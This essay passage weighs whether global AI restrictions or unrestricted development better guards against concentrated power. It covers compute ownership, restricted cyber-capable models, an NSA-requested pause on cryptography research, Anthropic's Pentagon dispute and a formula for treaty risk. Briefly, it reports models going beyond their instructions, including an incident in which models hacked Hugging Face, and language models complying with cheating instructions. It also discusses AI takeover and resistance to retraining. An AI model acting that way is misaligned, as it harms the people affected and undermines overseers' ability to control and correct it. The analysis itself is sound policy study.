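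The export controls failed for several reasons. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before giving up. His supporters also published the program's code as a book, because the government didn't restrict the export of books, and people overseas scanned it into their computers. Software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors. In court, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that publishing code was free speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength after a government review.

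Barnett's worry that controlling algorithms would mean restricting speech was justified in this case, since the government did try to restrict the publication of code. But programmers, companies and judges defeated the attempt within about a decade, and it didn't lead to a police state. Their victory shifted power from intelligence agencies to ordinary people. Given this outcome, Jeremy Howard's belief that governments can't stop model weights from spreading looks reasonable.

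But encryption spreads power more evenly than AI does. A cheap laptop can encrypt a message so well that a government with a thousand times as much computing power can't read it. With AI, the extra computing power would still give the government an advantage, as it does for the ministry in Pope's argument. Controls that cover chips may also last longer than the ones on encryption did, because chips are physical goods, whereas encryption code could be exported in a printed book.

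## Who commands the strongest AI systems in 2026

The world's AI chips are already concentrated in a few places, without any treaty. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

### Chips and the companies that own them

By these figures, which come largely from customs records, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Plan A assumes a ten-to-one lead before the deal. Smuggling makes the Chinese share hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's compute.

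Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, so American export controls may have missed about 3% of the world's supply in one country alone. Plan A's designers expect officials to miss only 1.5% of existing chips worldwide. Under their treaty, though, Chinese officials would help find the chips, which they have no reason to do now.

China can't easily make up the difference itself. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026). This dependence on one company would make a treaty easier to inspect, but the US government already uses it to limit how much AI other countries can have. Critics of a treaty worry, among other things, that it would let one state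 dominate others, which to some extent is already happening.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone had about a quarter. If the other four had equal shares, each would have 11.5%, and the concentration index that Johnson and colleagues used for websites would be at least 25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154. Nine companies of equal size would score about the same, which is far from a monopoly. But the five companies' share grew by eight percentage points in under two years without a global restriction to protect them.

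The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent it to them. Google also builds models that compete with theirs. Even a developer with some of the best models in the world would have great difficulty continuing if a few cloud companies stopped renting to it.

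Frontier developers also don't use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. Google DeepMind used a little under half of Google's 5 million. The four therefore had around 40% of the total, leaving many chips on which other organizations could run open models. Pope's ministry with a million AI assistants would have to compete with many other customers for chips.

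New competitors face enormous costs. Four million H100-equivalents divided among three developers is about 1.3 million each. At the price the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave for 2025, roughly $31,000 per H100, that many chips would cost about $40 billion. Newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power, and a developer can rent instead of buying, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it is 400 times the $100 million that Jeremy Howard gave as the cost of a leading model in 2023. (His figure covered one model, while a modern company needs chips for research and customers as well.)

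Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models that the public can use. Meta and xAI have the money to compete with them. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are a few months behind. The six leading Chinese developers take in about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they may need continued funding from investors or the Chinese government to keep publishing models.

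### Who may use the best models

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

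The program seems to have done a lot of good. By 2 June, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organizations, in more than fifteen countries, to join.

Forethought had also recommended giving defenders such tools first, but with several branches of government overseeing the most dangerous AI. In this case, a private company chose the defenders. Its first choices included some of the richest companies in the world, among them three of the five that own most AI compute. A hospital or newspaper in a country without a partner had to wait for others to fix the software it used. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and publishing the model would probably have been worse.

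The American government soon had some control over these systems too. Anthropic had to withdraw a later version, Mythos 5, and could restore it to a set of American organizations only after the government approved. According to TechSpot, a June agreement let the company release Mythos and a related model, Fable, after a shutdown over security concerns. Congress had passed none of the bills now before it, but officials could cut off users' access to a model through export controls, which required no new law.

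Most people now get a restricted version of the system that vetted organizations use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public model, Fable 5.2, are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help with risky work in cybersecurity and biology. On a test of scientific research where these safeguards sometimes intervene, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. So in most fields, the public gets nearly everything the vetted organizations get. This is much better for the distribution of power than keeping the whole model secret, and it weakens Howard's prediction that safety rules would leave the public with inferior AI.

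The gap is wide only in the fields where the company wants it to be. That is sensible if the company chose those fields to prevent attacks, but customers cannot make it choose differently. By default, Mythos users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse, although some customers are exempt.

OpenAI has a similar policy. On 1 September it announced that it would soon release its Astra model widely but give trusted testers first access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies also have unreleased models that only their own staff, and sometimes the government, can use. Those models are the hardest part of the capability gap to measure, and they turned out to be quite important this autumn.

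### The government asks for a pause

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing the cryptographic weaknesses its models found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither discovery affected any system in use.

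Anthropic and OpenAI each later learned from tests of their unreleased models that part of the mathematics behind internet encryption was weaker than people had thought, and both told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. American intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

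The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, asked the companies to stop. According to a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had been holding off since October, Google brought its cryptography research to a near standstill in November, and OpenAI also paused. These details come from two unnamed people, and the public learned of the request only in December. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organizations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

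Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement that didn't mention any pause. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the American post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, apparently as a polite objection to the NSA's approach.

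According to Geo News, the NSA is considering stricter rules under which people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any important code-breaking result first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called a special case. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics, because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't.

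This is a strong example for opponents of global restrictions. A spy agency privately asked for a pause, no legislature voted on it, and the agency may end up with exclusive knowledge of how to read other people's messages. Bostrom predicted something similar when he warned about pauses that exempt national security. Matthew Barnett's worry about restricting ideas also looks more realistic, since some foreign cryptographers could reportedly lose access to their own research once the government classified it. The source who said the pause had set Anthropic back almost two months also said that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind.

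However, this happened without a treaty, and a treaty binding all countries might have removed the fear of China that seems to have driven much of the secrecy. Before the NSA stepped in, a few private researchers knew about weaknesses that could have let their employers read an enormous number of secrets, which is the kind of power people fear from controllable AI in few hands. The companies reported the weaknesses promptly, but no outsider could have forced them to, because no outsider knew the weaknesses existed.

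The NSA's role also seems to extend beyond codes. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he considers the cooperation over encryption smart. A secret regime has few of the protections that treaty designers propose, such as published results or inspectors from a rival country. Someone who opposes a treaty because it would give officials power over AI should compare it with this arrangement rather than with unregulated companies.

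### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

A dispute over military contracts tested whether a company can refuse the government. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous lethal weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes these February dates from a court's opinion.

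On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Hegseth's decision also barred contractors from using them for defense work, so it could cost the company far more than one contract.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

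| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks one designation |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other |
| Late August | Lin rules for Anthropic and blocks the first designation permanently |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks all the judges of that court to rehear the case |

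Lin thought the department was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. In March she called it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. She also doubted that Claude was dangerous, because the government kept using it. According to TechSpot, the military had used Claude in the January raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran.

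The appeals court took the department's fear more seriously. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized and necessary. This reasoning assumes that the maker keeps control of a model after selling access to it. A general who relies on Claude has to consider that Anthropic might decide what the model refuses to do, so a government that wants complete control over military AI has good reason to want the weights, or at least a more compliant supplier.

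The law isn't settled yet. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) wrote in November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

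Anthropic has kept its two prohibitions, and no court has ordered it to drop them. But the Pentagon can stop using Claude whatever the judges decide, since even Lin's ruling didn't require it to stay a customer. MeriTalk reports that officials said they had completed about two-thirds of the switch to other suppliers by June. Competitors, including OpenAI, were preparing to take over parts of Anthropic's government work.

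Competition among developers protected the government here more than it protected the public. If Anthropic had been the only company able to make such a model, its refusal might have forced the Pentagon to negotiate. With several suppliers, a government can keep looking until it finds one that agrees. Buying from several companies, as Forethought recommends, is still a good precaution against a compromised model, but it makes one company's principles a weak substitute for laws about what the military may do.

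Both sides of the debate over AI restrictions can cite this dispute. A government willing to blacklist a company over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons is not well suited to license all frontier AI. If it had also controlled who could buy chips, Anthropic would have had much less room to refuse. But leaving development unrestricted hasn't kept the state out, since the government already had enough power to punish the company and could easily have found compliant AI elsewhere.

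### Whom do the models obey?

A company's refusal matters less if the model will do anything a user asks. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied a small version of this problem in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. People rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them. They could tell it how much to favor profit over accuracy without explicitly telling it to lie, and fewer than one in five of them stayed honest.

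In another part of the research, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and language models to carry out. When the instructions called for full cheating, the human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied at rates from around 60% to well over 90%. The difference was similar in a game about evading taxes.

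This supports Pope's claim that AI is easier to command than people are, and Forethought's worry about losing people's power to refuse orders. It also suggests that people ask for worse things when they can ask vaguely, which a minister with an AI civil service could do routinely. But the stakes were tiny, and a model that helps someone cheat at dice might still refuse to help arrest the opposition. The models tested are also old by now.

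Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. The most effective was an explicit ban on cheating in the specific task, placed right beside the user's request, but even that didn't stop every model. General reminders about ethics helped least. These results are a little discouraging for efforts to prevent coups with written principles, because nobody can list every illegal order in advance.

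Developers have nevertheless written such principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. No user or business customer can remove this prohibition. For less extreme cases, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. Past tyrants needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those people and to refuse as they might, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

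It directly answers the argument about replacing people who might refuse, and few governments have written anything as explicit for their own software. But it has two large gaps. One is that the constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose public models, while some specialized models follow different rules, and an army is the kind of customer that might want a specialized model.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to resist correction by the company's legitimate decision-makers. If they were doing something terrible, Claude could stop helping, but it shouldn't lie to them, sabotage their work or try to avoid retraining. This is sensible because an AI that fights its makers whenever it thinks they are wrong would be dangerous if it were misaligned. But it also lets the people who control training remove the prohibition on seizing power. Forethought's outside auditors would be useful mainly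 for catching anyone who did this.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks the company's own basic rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products with its models, then instructions from users. In versions published since 2025, OpenAI has also promised not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or persecution, or to undermine people's autonomy and participation in civic life. As with Anthropic, these limits bind customers more firmly than they bind the company, which can rewrite them.

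Such rules let developers decide a question that used to belong to legislatures and courts. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" had a respectable argument behind it, because elected governments are supposed to decide what armies do, and Amodei is unelected. But the law was written for armies made of people. As Davidson pointed out, it may be legal to program military robots to follow only the president. Until legislators change that, a developer's prohibition may be the only rule against it.

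Published rules are also weak evidence of how a model will behave under pressure. In the most useful test, a head of state or a company's executives would give a series of plausible orders, each slightly worse than the last, to the version of the model they would actually use. Outsiders can't run that test on specialized or unreleased models unless the developer lets them.

AI models don't always stay within their instructions. No one at OpenAI intended for its models to hack Hugging Face in July, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. The incident counts against the view that AI is easy to control, which leads some people to oppose a pause, and against the idea that a ruler would have perfectly obedient machines. But a ruler doesn't need perfect obedience. Small groups have taken over countries using human soldiers,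 who also misunderstand orders and sometimes do worse things than their commanders asked.

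## How the comparison changes with the assumptions

If nobody can control the most capable AI, a would-be dictator can't safely use it to take over, because it might win the coup and then keep power itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that countries racing to dominate each other could all end up under a superintelligence that none of them controls. This risk of losing control is the main reason to restrict AI, so the case for a treaty is stronger the less controllable AI is. If people can control AI, that reason weakens and the danger from whoever commands it grows.

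*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes this as a tradeoff. Someone plotting to take over a country can't carry out a long plan with AI that doesn't reliably follow instructions. Training AI to be more obedient makes it less likely to take power for itself but more useful to a person who wants power. If an AI serves only one group's aims, nothing limits how badly it may treat everyone else, because their wishes don't count.

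The tradeoff isn't strict, since AI can be partly controllable. A tyrant might control it well enough to do terrible damage but soon lose control of it, which would combine both dangers. Some measures also reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest independent risk assessments before release and legal liability for harm, neither of which requires a worldwide ban.

### A formula for the comparison

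Let c be the chance that the most capable AI stays controllable. If it does, let h be the chance that its controllers seize lasting power. If it doesn't, let m be the chance that the AI takes power itself. A treaty changes h to h′ and m to m′, and enforcing it adds a chance t of lasting tyranny.

The total risk is ch + (1 − c)m without the treaty and ch′ + (1 − c)m′ + t with it. The treaty therefore lowers the total risk if

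t < c(h − h′) + (1 − c)(m − m′).

The right-hand side is the limit on t, or the most tyranny that enforcement can add before the treaty does more harm than good.

Suppose h is 10% and m is 30%. A treaty that spreads power might cut h to 5% and m to 10%. If c is 90%, the limit on t is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5%. Suppose instead that the treaty gives its enforcers a near-monopoly on advanced AI, so that m still falls to 10% but h rises to 15%. The limit is then 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 20 = −2.5%. A negative limit means the treaty raises the total risk even if enforcement adds no tyranny.

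| Chance that AI stays controllable (c) | Total risk without a treaty | Limit on t if the treaty spreads power | Limit on t if enforcers get a near-monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 5% | −5% |
| 90% | 12% | 6.5% | −2.5% |
| 80% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show what each side has to believe. In the top row, misaligned AI no longer affects the calculation, so the limit is h − h′. Someone certain that AI will be controllable can't conclude from that alone that a treaty is a mistake. They also have to think that the treaty would do little to restrain the controllers, or that enforcing it would create more tyranny than it prevented.

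In the bottom row, even a treaty that gives its enforcers a near-monopoly lowers the total risk if it raises the risk of tyranny by less than 7.5 percentage points. Even if they agreed about all of the treaty's political effects, someone who puts c at 50% could reasonably sign it while someone who puts c at 90% could reasonably refuse.

The design of the treaty matters a great deal to people who think AI is probably controllable. At c = 90%, giving the enforcers a near-monopoly lowers the limit by 9 points, whereas cutting c from 90% to 50% raises the limit on the power-spreading treaty by only 6 points.

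Tests of controllability should change people's estimates of c. For example, developers could train hidden aims into models and ask independent auditors to find them. If the auditors kept succeeding as models became more capable, people who fear misaligned AI should raise c. If they succeeded with weak models but failed with strong ones, people who think AI is easy to control should lower c. But anyone who raises c also has to give more weight to h, so evidence that AI can be controlled isn't automatically an argument against restrictions.

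### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats t as unrelated to c, but a treaty is probably harder to enforce if AI is controllable. An example in Joseph Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* helps show why. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.) In it, if one country rushes to build superintelligence while its rival holds back, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise that country wins. If both hold back, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere between victory for one and victory for the other.

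Suppose a government values winning at 100, sharing power at 60 and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, holding back too is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, while rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. The government would keep to the treaty without much coercion. But if AI is sure to stay under control, nobody risks extinction, so rushing is worth 100 and holding back only 60. Both governments would want to cheat, and the treaty would need much more coercion. This helps Belrose's case, because a high c would both lower the limit on t and raise t.

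A treaty could also change c, since one of its main purposes is to give researchers time to make AI more controllable. Under the power-spreading treaty, raising c from 50% to 90% lowers the total risk, before counting t, from 7.5% to 5.5%. Under the near-monopoly, the same increase raises the risk from 12.5% to 14.5%, because the enforcers are more dangerous than the misaligned AI. Alignment research is therefore a better reason for a treaty if nobody has exclusive use of the results.

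In the formula, people can also seize power only if the most capable AI is controllable. But weaker, more obedient AI might be enough for a coup, even if no one could control superintelligence. Someone with a low c therefore still has reason to worry about human controllers and how a treaty deals with them.

Waiting for more evidence might improve the decision. At c = 90%, the near-monopoly treaty raises the total risk by 2.5 points before counting t. If governments could first find out whether AI was controllable, and adopt the treaty only if it wasn't, the treaty would instead lower the risk by 2 points (10% of 20). This favors what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", or preparing to restrict AI without yet doing so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably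 predict when AI will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another.

The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI. Bostrom estimates that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and aging. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If waiting makes AI safer, some delay can be worthwhile. Suppose that uncontrolled AI would kill everyone if it took power, and that safety research halves this risk every year. At c = 50%, the initial risk is 15%, and Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about two years. At c = 90%, the initial risk is 3%, and the best delay is zero.

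Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's calculation makes people too impatient. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, while Carlsmith uses the actual figure of about 0.75%, which would lengthen the two delays to about four years and 1.5 years. Bostrom also deliberately leaves out future generations, which Carlsmith thinks should count for a lot. But Carlsmith also criticizes people who want AI to be almost perfectly safe before a pause ends, since wars and pandemics could happen in the meantime.

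Finally, the formula assumes that human tyranny and rule by AI are equally bad. If human tyranny is half as bad, the limit at c = 90% rises from 6.5% to 8.5% for the power-spreading treaty and from −2.5% to −0.5% for the near-monopoly. If it is twice as bad, the limits fall to 5.5% and −3.5%. In this example, a twofold disagreement about severity changes the limit less than a disagreement about who gets to use the AI.

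### How long would the restriction last?

Barnett worries that better algorithms would make a long restriction ever more intrusive, and Carlsmith gives a rough timetable for this. The timetable is based on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an illegal project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Across the plausible range of 5 to 14 months per halving, the smaller project would take anywhere from under three years to almost eight.

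The Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year. Without controls on research into better algorithms, its limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same assurance. The institute says that monitoring home computers would be wrong and might be impossible, so it wants to stop the research instead. But Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would be much scarier than inspecting chips.

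Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably stop the most dangerous projects for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. The early years would also be the most valuable for alignment research. If so, m falls mostly in the early years and t rises mostly in the later ones, and a treaty could be worth having for five years but not for thirty. The institute replies that alignment may be so hard that five years wouldn't be enough. It would rather prepare for a long halt that governments can shorten than a short one they have to extend.

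A few years of experience with a restriction would settle much of this. Algorithms could well improve far more slowly once companies stopped their largest training runs, since researchers use a lot of compute for experiments. If they did, critics like Barnett should expect a long restriction to need much less policing. But if small groups kept matching the paused frontier every two or three years, supporters of a decades-long halt would have to either accept very intrusive surveillance or end the halt earlier.

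### Do rival controllers restrain each other?

If rivals keep each other in check, h is low even without a treaty, so a treaty can't reduce it much. Suppose h is 3% and a treaty cuts it to 2%, with m and m′ as before. At c = 90%, the limit on t is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9%. If rivals don't keep each other in check, and h is 20% and a treaty cuts it to 5%, the limit is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 15.5%.

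Experts disagree about whether one country could use superintelligence to dominate the rest. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile shield. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation that now protects weaker powers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems, even ones designed by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal the technology before it gives anyone a lasting advantage.

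Even if Fearon is right, rivalry has risks. A government that wrongly feared a first strike might attack first in a crisis. Rivals also have reason to skimp on safety, so the competition that lowers h could raise m and make AI less controllable.

Rivalry between countries does little to protect citizens from their own government. If the United States became a dictatorship, China could stop it from ruling the world without helping any Americans. So h could be low for world domination but high for domestic tyranny, and a treaty between the two governments might lower it only for world domination.

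The most useful thing to watch is whether the leading developer's advantage grows as AI takes over more of AI research. If the leader pulls further ahead with several new models in a row, people who rely on competition should worry much more about a monopoly. If followers still catch up within months after the leader has automated most of its research, people who expect one winner should worry less. Outsiders can observe this only if companies disclose what their unreleased models can do.

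### May the enforcers use advanced AI themselves?

Carlsmith thinks a national AI regulator could work like an aviation regulator, which can ground an unsafe plane without owning an airline. It would examine each company's evidence that its next model is safe, then allow or forbid the model. Such a regulator would have considerable power, but it wouldn't command the AI. In the formula, t might rise a little while h′ stayed low.

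Carlsmith finds this separation much harder to maintain between countries. To judge whether an American model was safe, an international body might need to know how the developers trained it. The American government would expect Chinese staff to pass on the secrets, which could speed up any illegal Chinese project, and China would have the same fear about Americans. Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods or by merging their work into one project. Alternatively, one country could become strong enough to force restrictions on the others. Carlsmith worries most about the single project and the dominant country, because in both cases the people enforcing the restrictions would also control the most powerful AI.

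The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a halt on building superintelligence, which would avoid this for a while. It admits that governments could abuse its proposed powers to track researchers and monitor training, but thinks the present path carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If a company succeeds in building an aligned superintelligence, the institute expects perhaps one to ten people to control it. The comparison is fair during the halt, when even the enforcers would lack superintelligence. But a global AI project might follow the halt, and whoever ran it could become the new controllers, so an estimate of h′ has to cover those years too.

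A treaty's text would provide early evidence. If negotiators exempted their security services or gave the inspectorate its own frontier models, supporters who want to prevent concentrated power should probably oppose the treaty unless they think c is quite low. Critics should be reassured if inspectors from a rival country entered a military data center, published their findings, and used AI no better than the public's. A promise to allow such inspections would be much weaker evidence, because governments tend to accept inspections in principle and then refuse the most important ones.

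### Which concentration is easier to undo?

A bad law and a permanent dictatorship both concentrate power, but people can recover from a bad law. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers effects that could easily have turned out otherwise but are likely to last for much of civilization's future. MacAskill finds "lock-in" hard to define usefully, partly because the word suggests a state that nobody can leave. But a ruler may be able to give up power and never want to. The important question for everyone else is whether they can remove the ruler against the ruler's will.

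Advanced AI could make this much harder. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI as capable as people could preserve a detailed set of aims perfectly and run institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years. Human dictatorships rarely last a century, because dictators die, their heirs want different things, and officials stop believing in the cause. AI officials with fixed aims wouldn't have these weaknesses.

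This is a good reason to think that tyranny by treaty enforcers would be easier to undo, as long as the treaty really kept advanced AI from them too. The enforcers would still need human inspectors, police and soldiers, who could refuse orders. If only one in four enforcement tyrannies proved lasting, the power-spreading treaty, with its 6.5% limit at c = 90%, could carry a 26% chance of tyranny, lasting or temporary, without raising the risk of lasting tyranny. That would still be a terrible gamble for the people who had to live through the tyranny, even if it eventually ended.

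But enforcers might not need advanced AI to stay in power. The models a treaty allowed could be good enough to read everyone's messages and find protest organizers. A worldwide regime would also leave opponents with no foreign country to flee to or get help from, which many past resistance movements had. If three in four enforcement tyrannies would last, rather than one in four, the same treaty could carry at most about a 9% chance of tyranny.

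A government can end a restriction in a day, but nobody can count on being able to shut down a superintelligence that resists. This favors delay when people are unsure. The argument is incomplete, though, because some losses from delay are also permanent. About 170,000 people die every day, and lifting a restriction later would not bring back those who died because it delayed a cure.

Treaty designers can make the powers they create easier to remove. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and including sunset clauses, which end the powers automatically unless governments renew them. The first expiry date would be a good test of whether the powers are temporary. If governments let some of them lapse, or allowed larger training runs once the evidence of danger had weakened, critics should worry less about a permanent regime. If governments renewed everything without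 a serious review, supporters should judge the treaty on the assumption that its powers will last.

The power of AI controllers also needs a test, such as whether a president would obey a court or legislature that ordered him to give up an AI system he badly wanted to keep. If he obeyed, people who fear controllable AI in few hands would have some reason to think that others could still take it away. If he ignored the order and the system kept working for him, opponents of a treaty could no longer assume that wrongly rejecting one would be easier to correct than wrongly adopting one.
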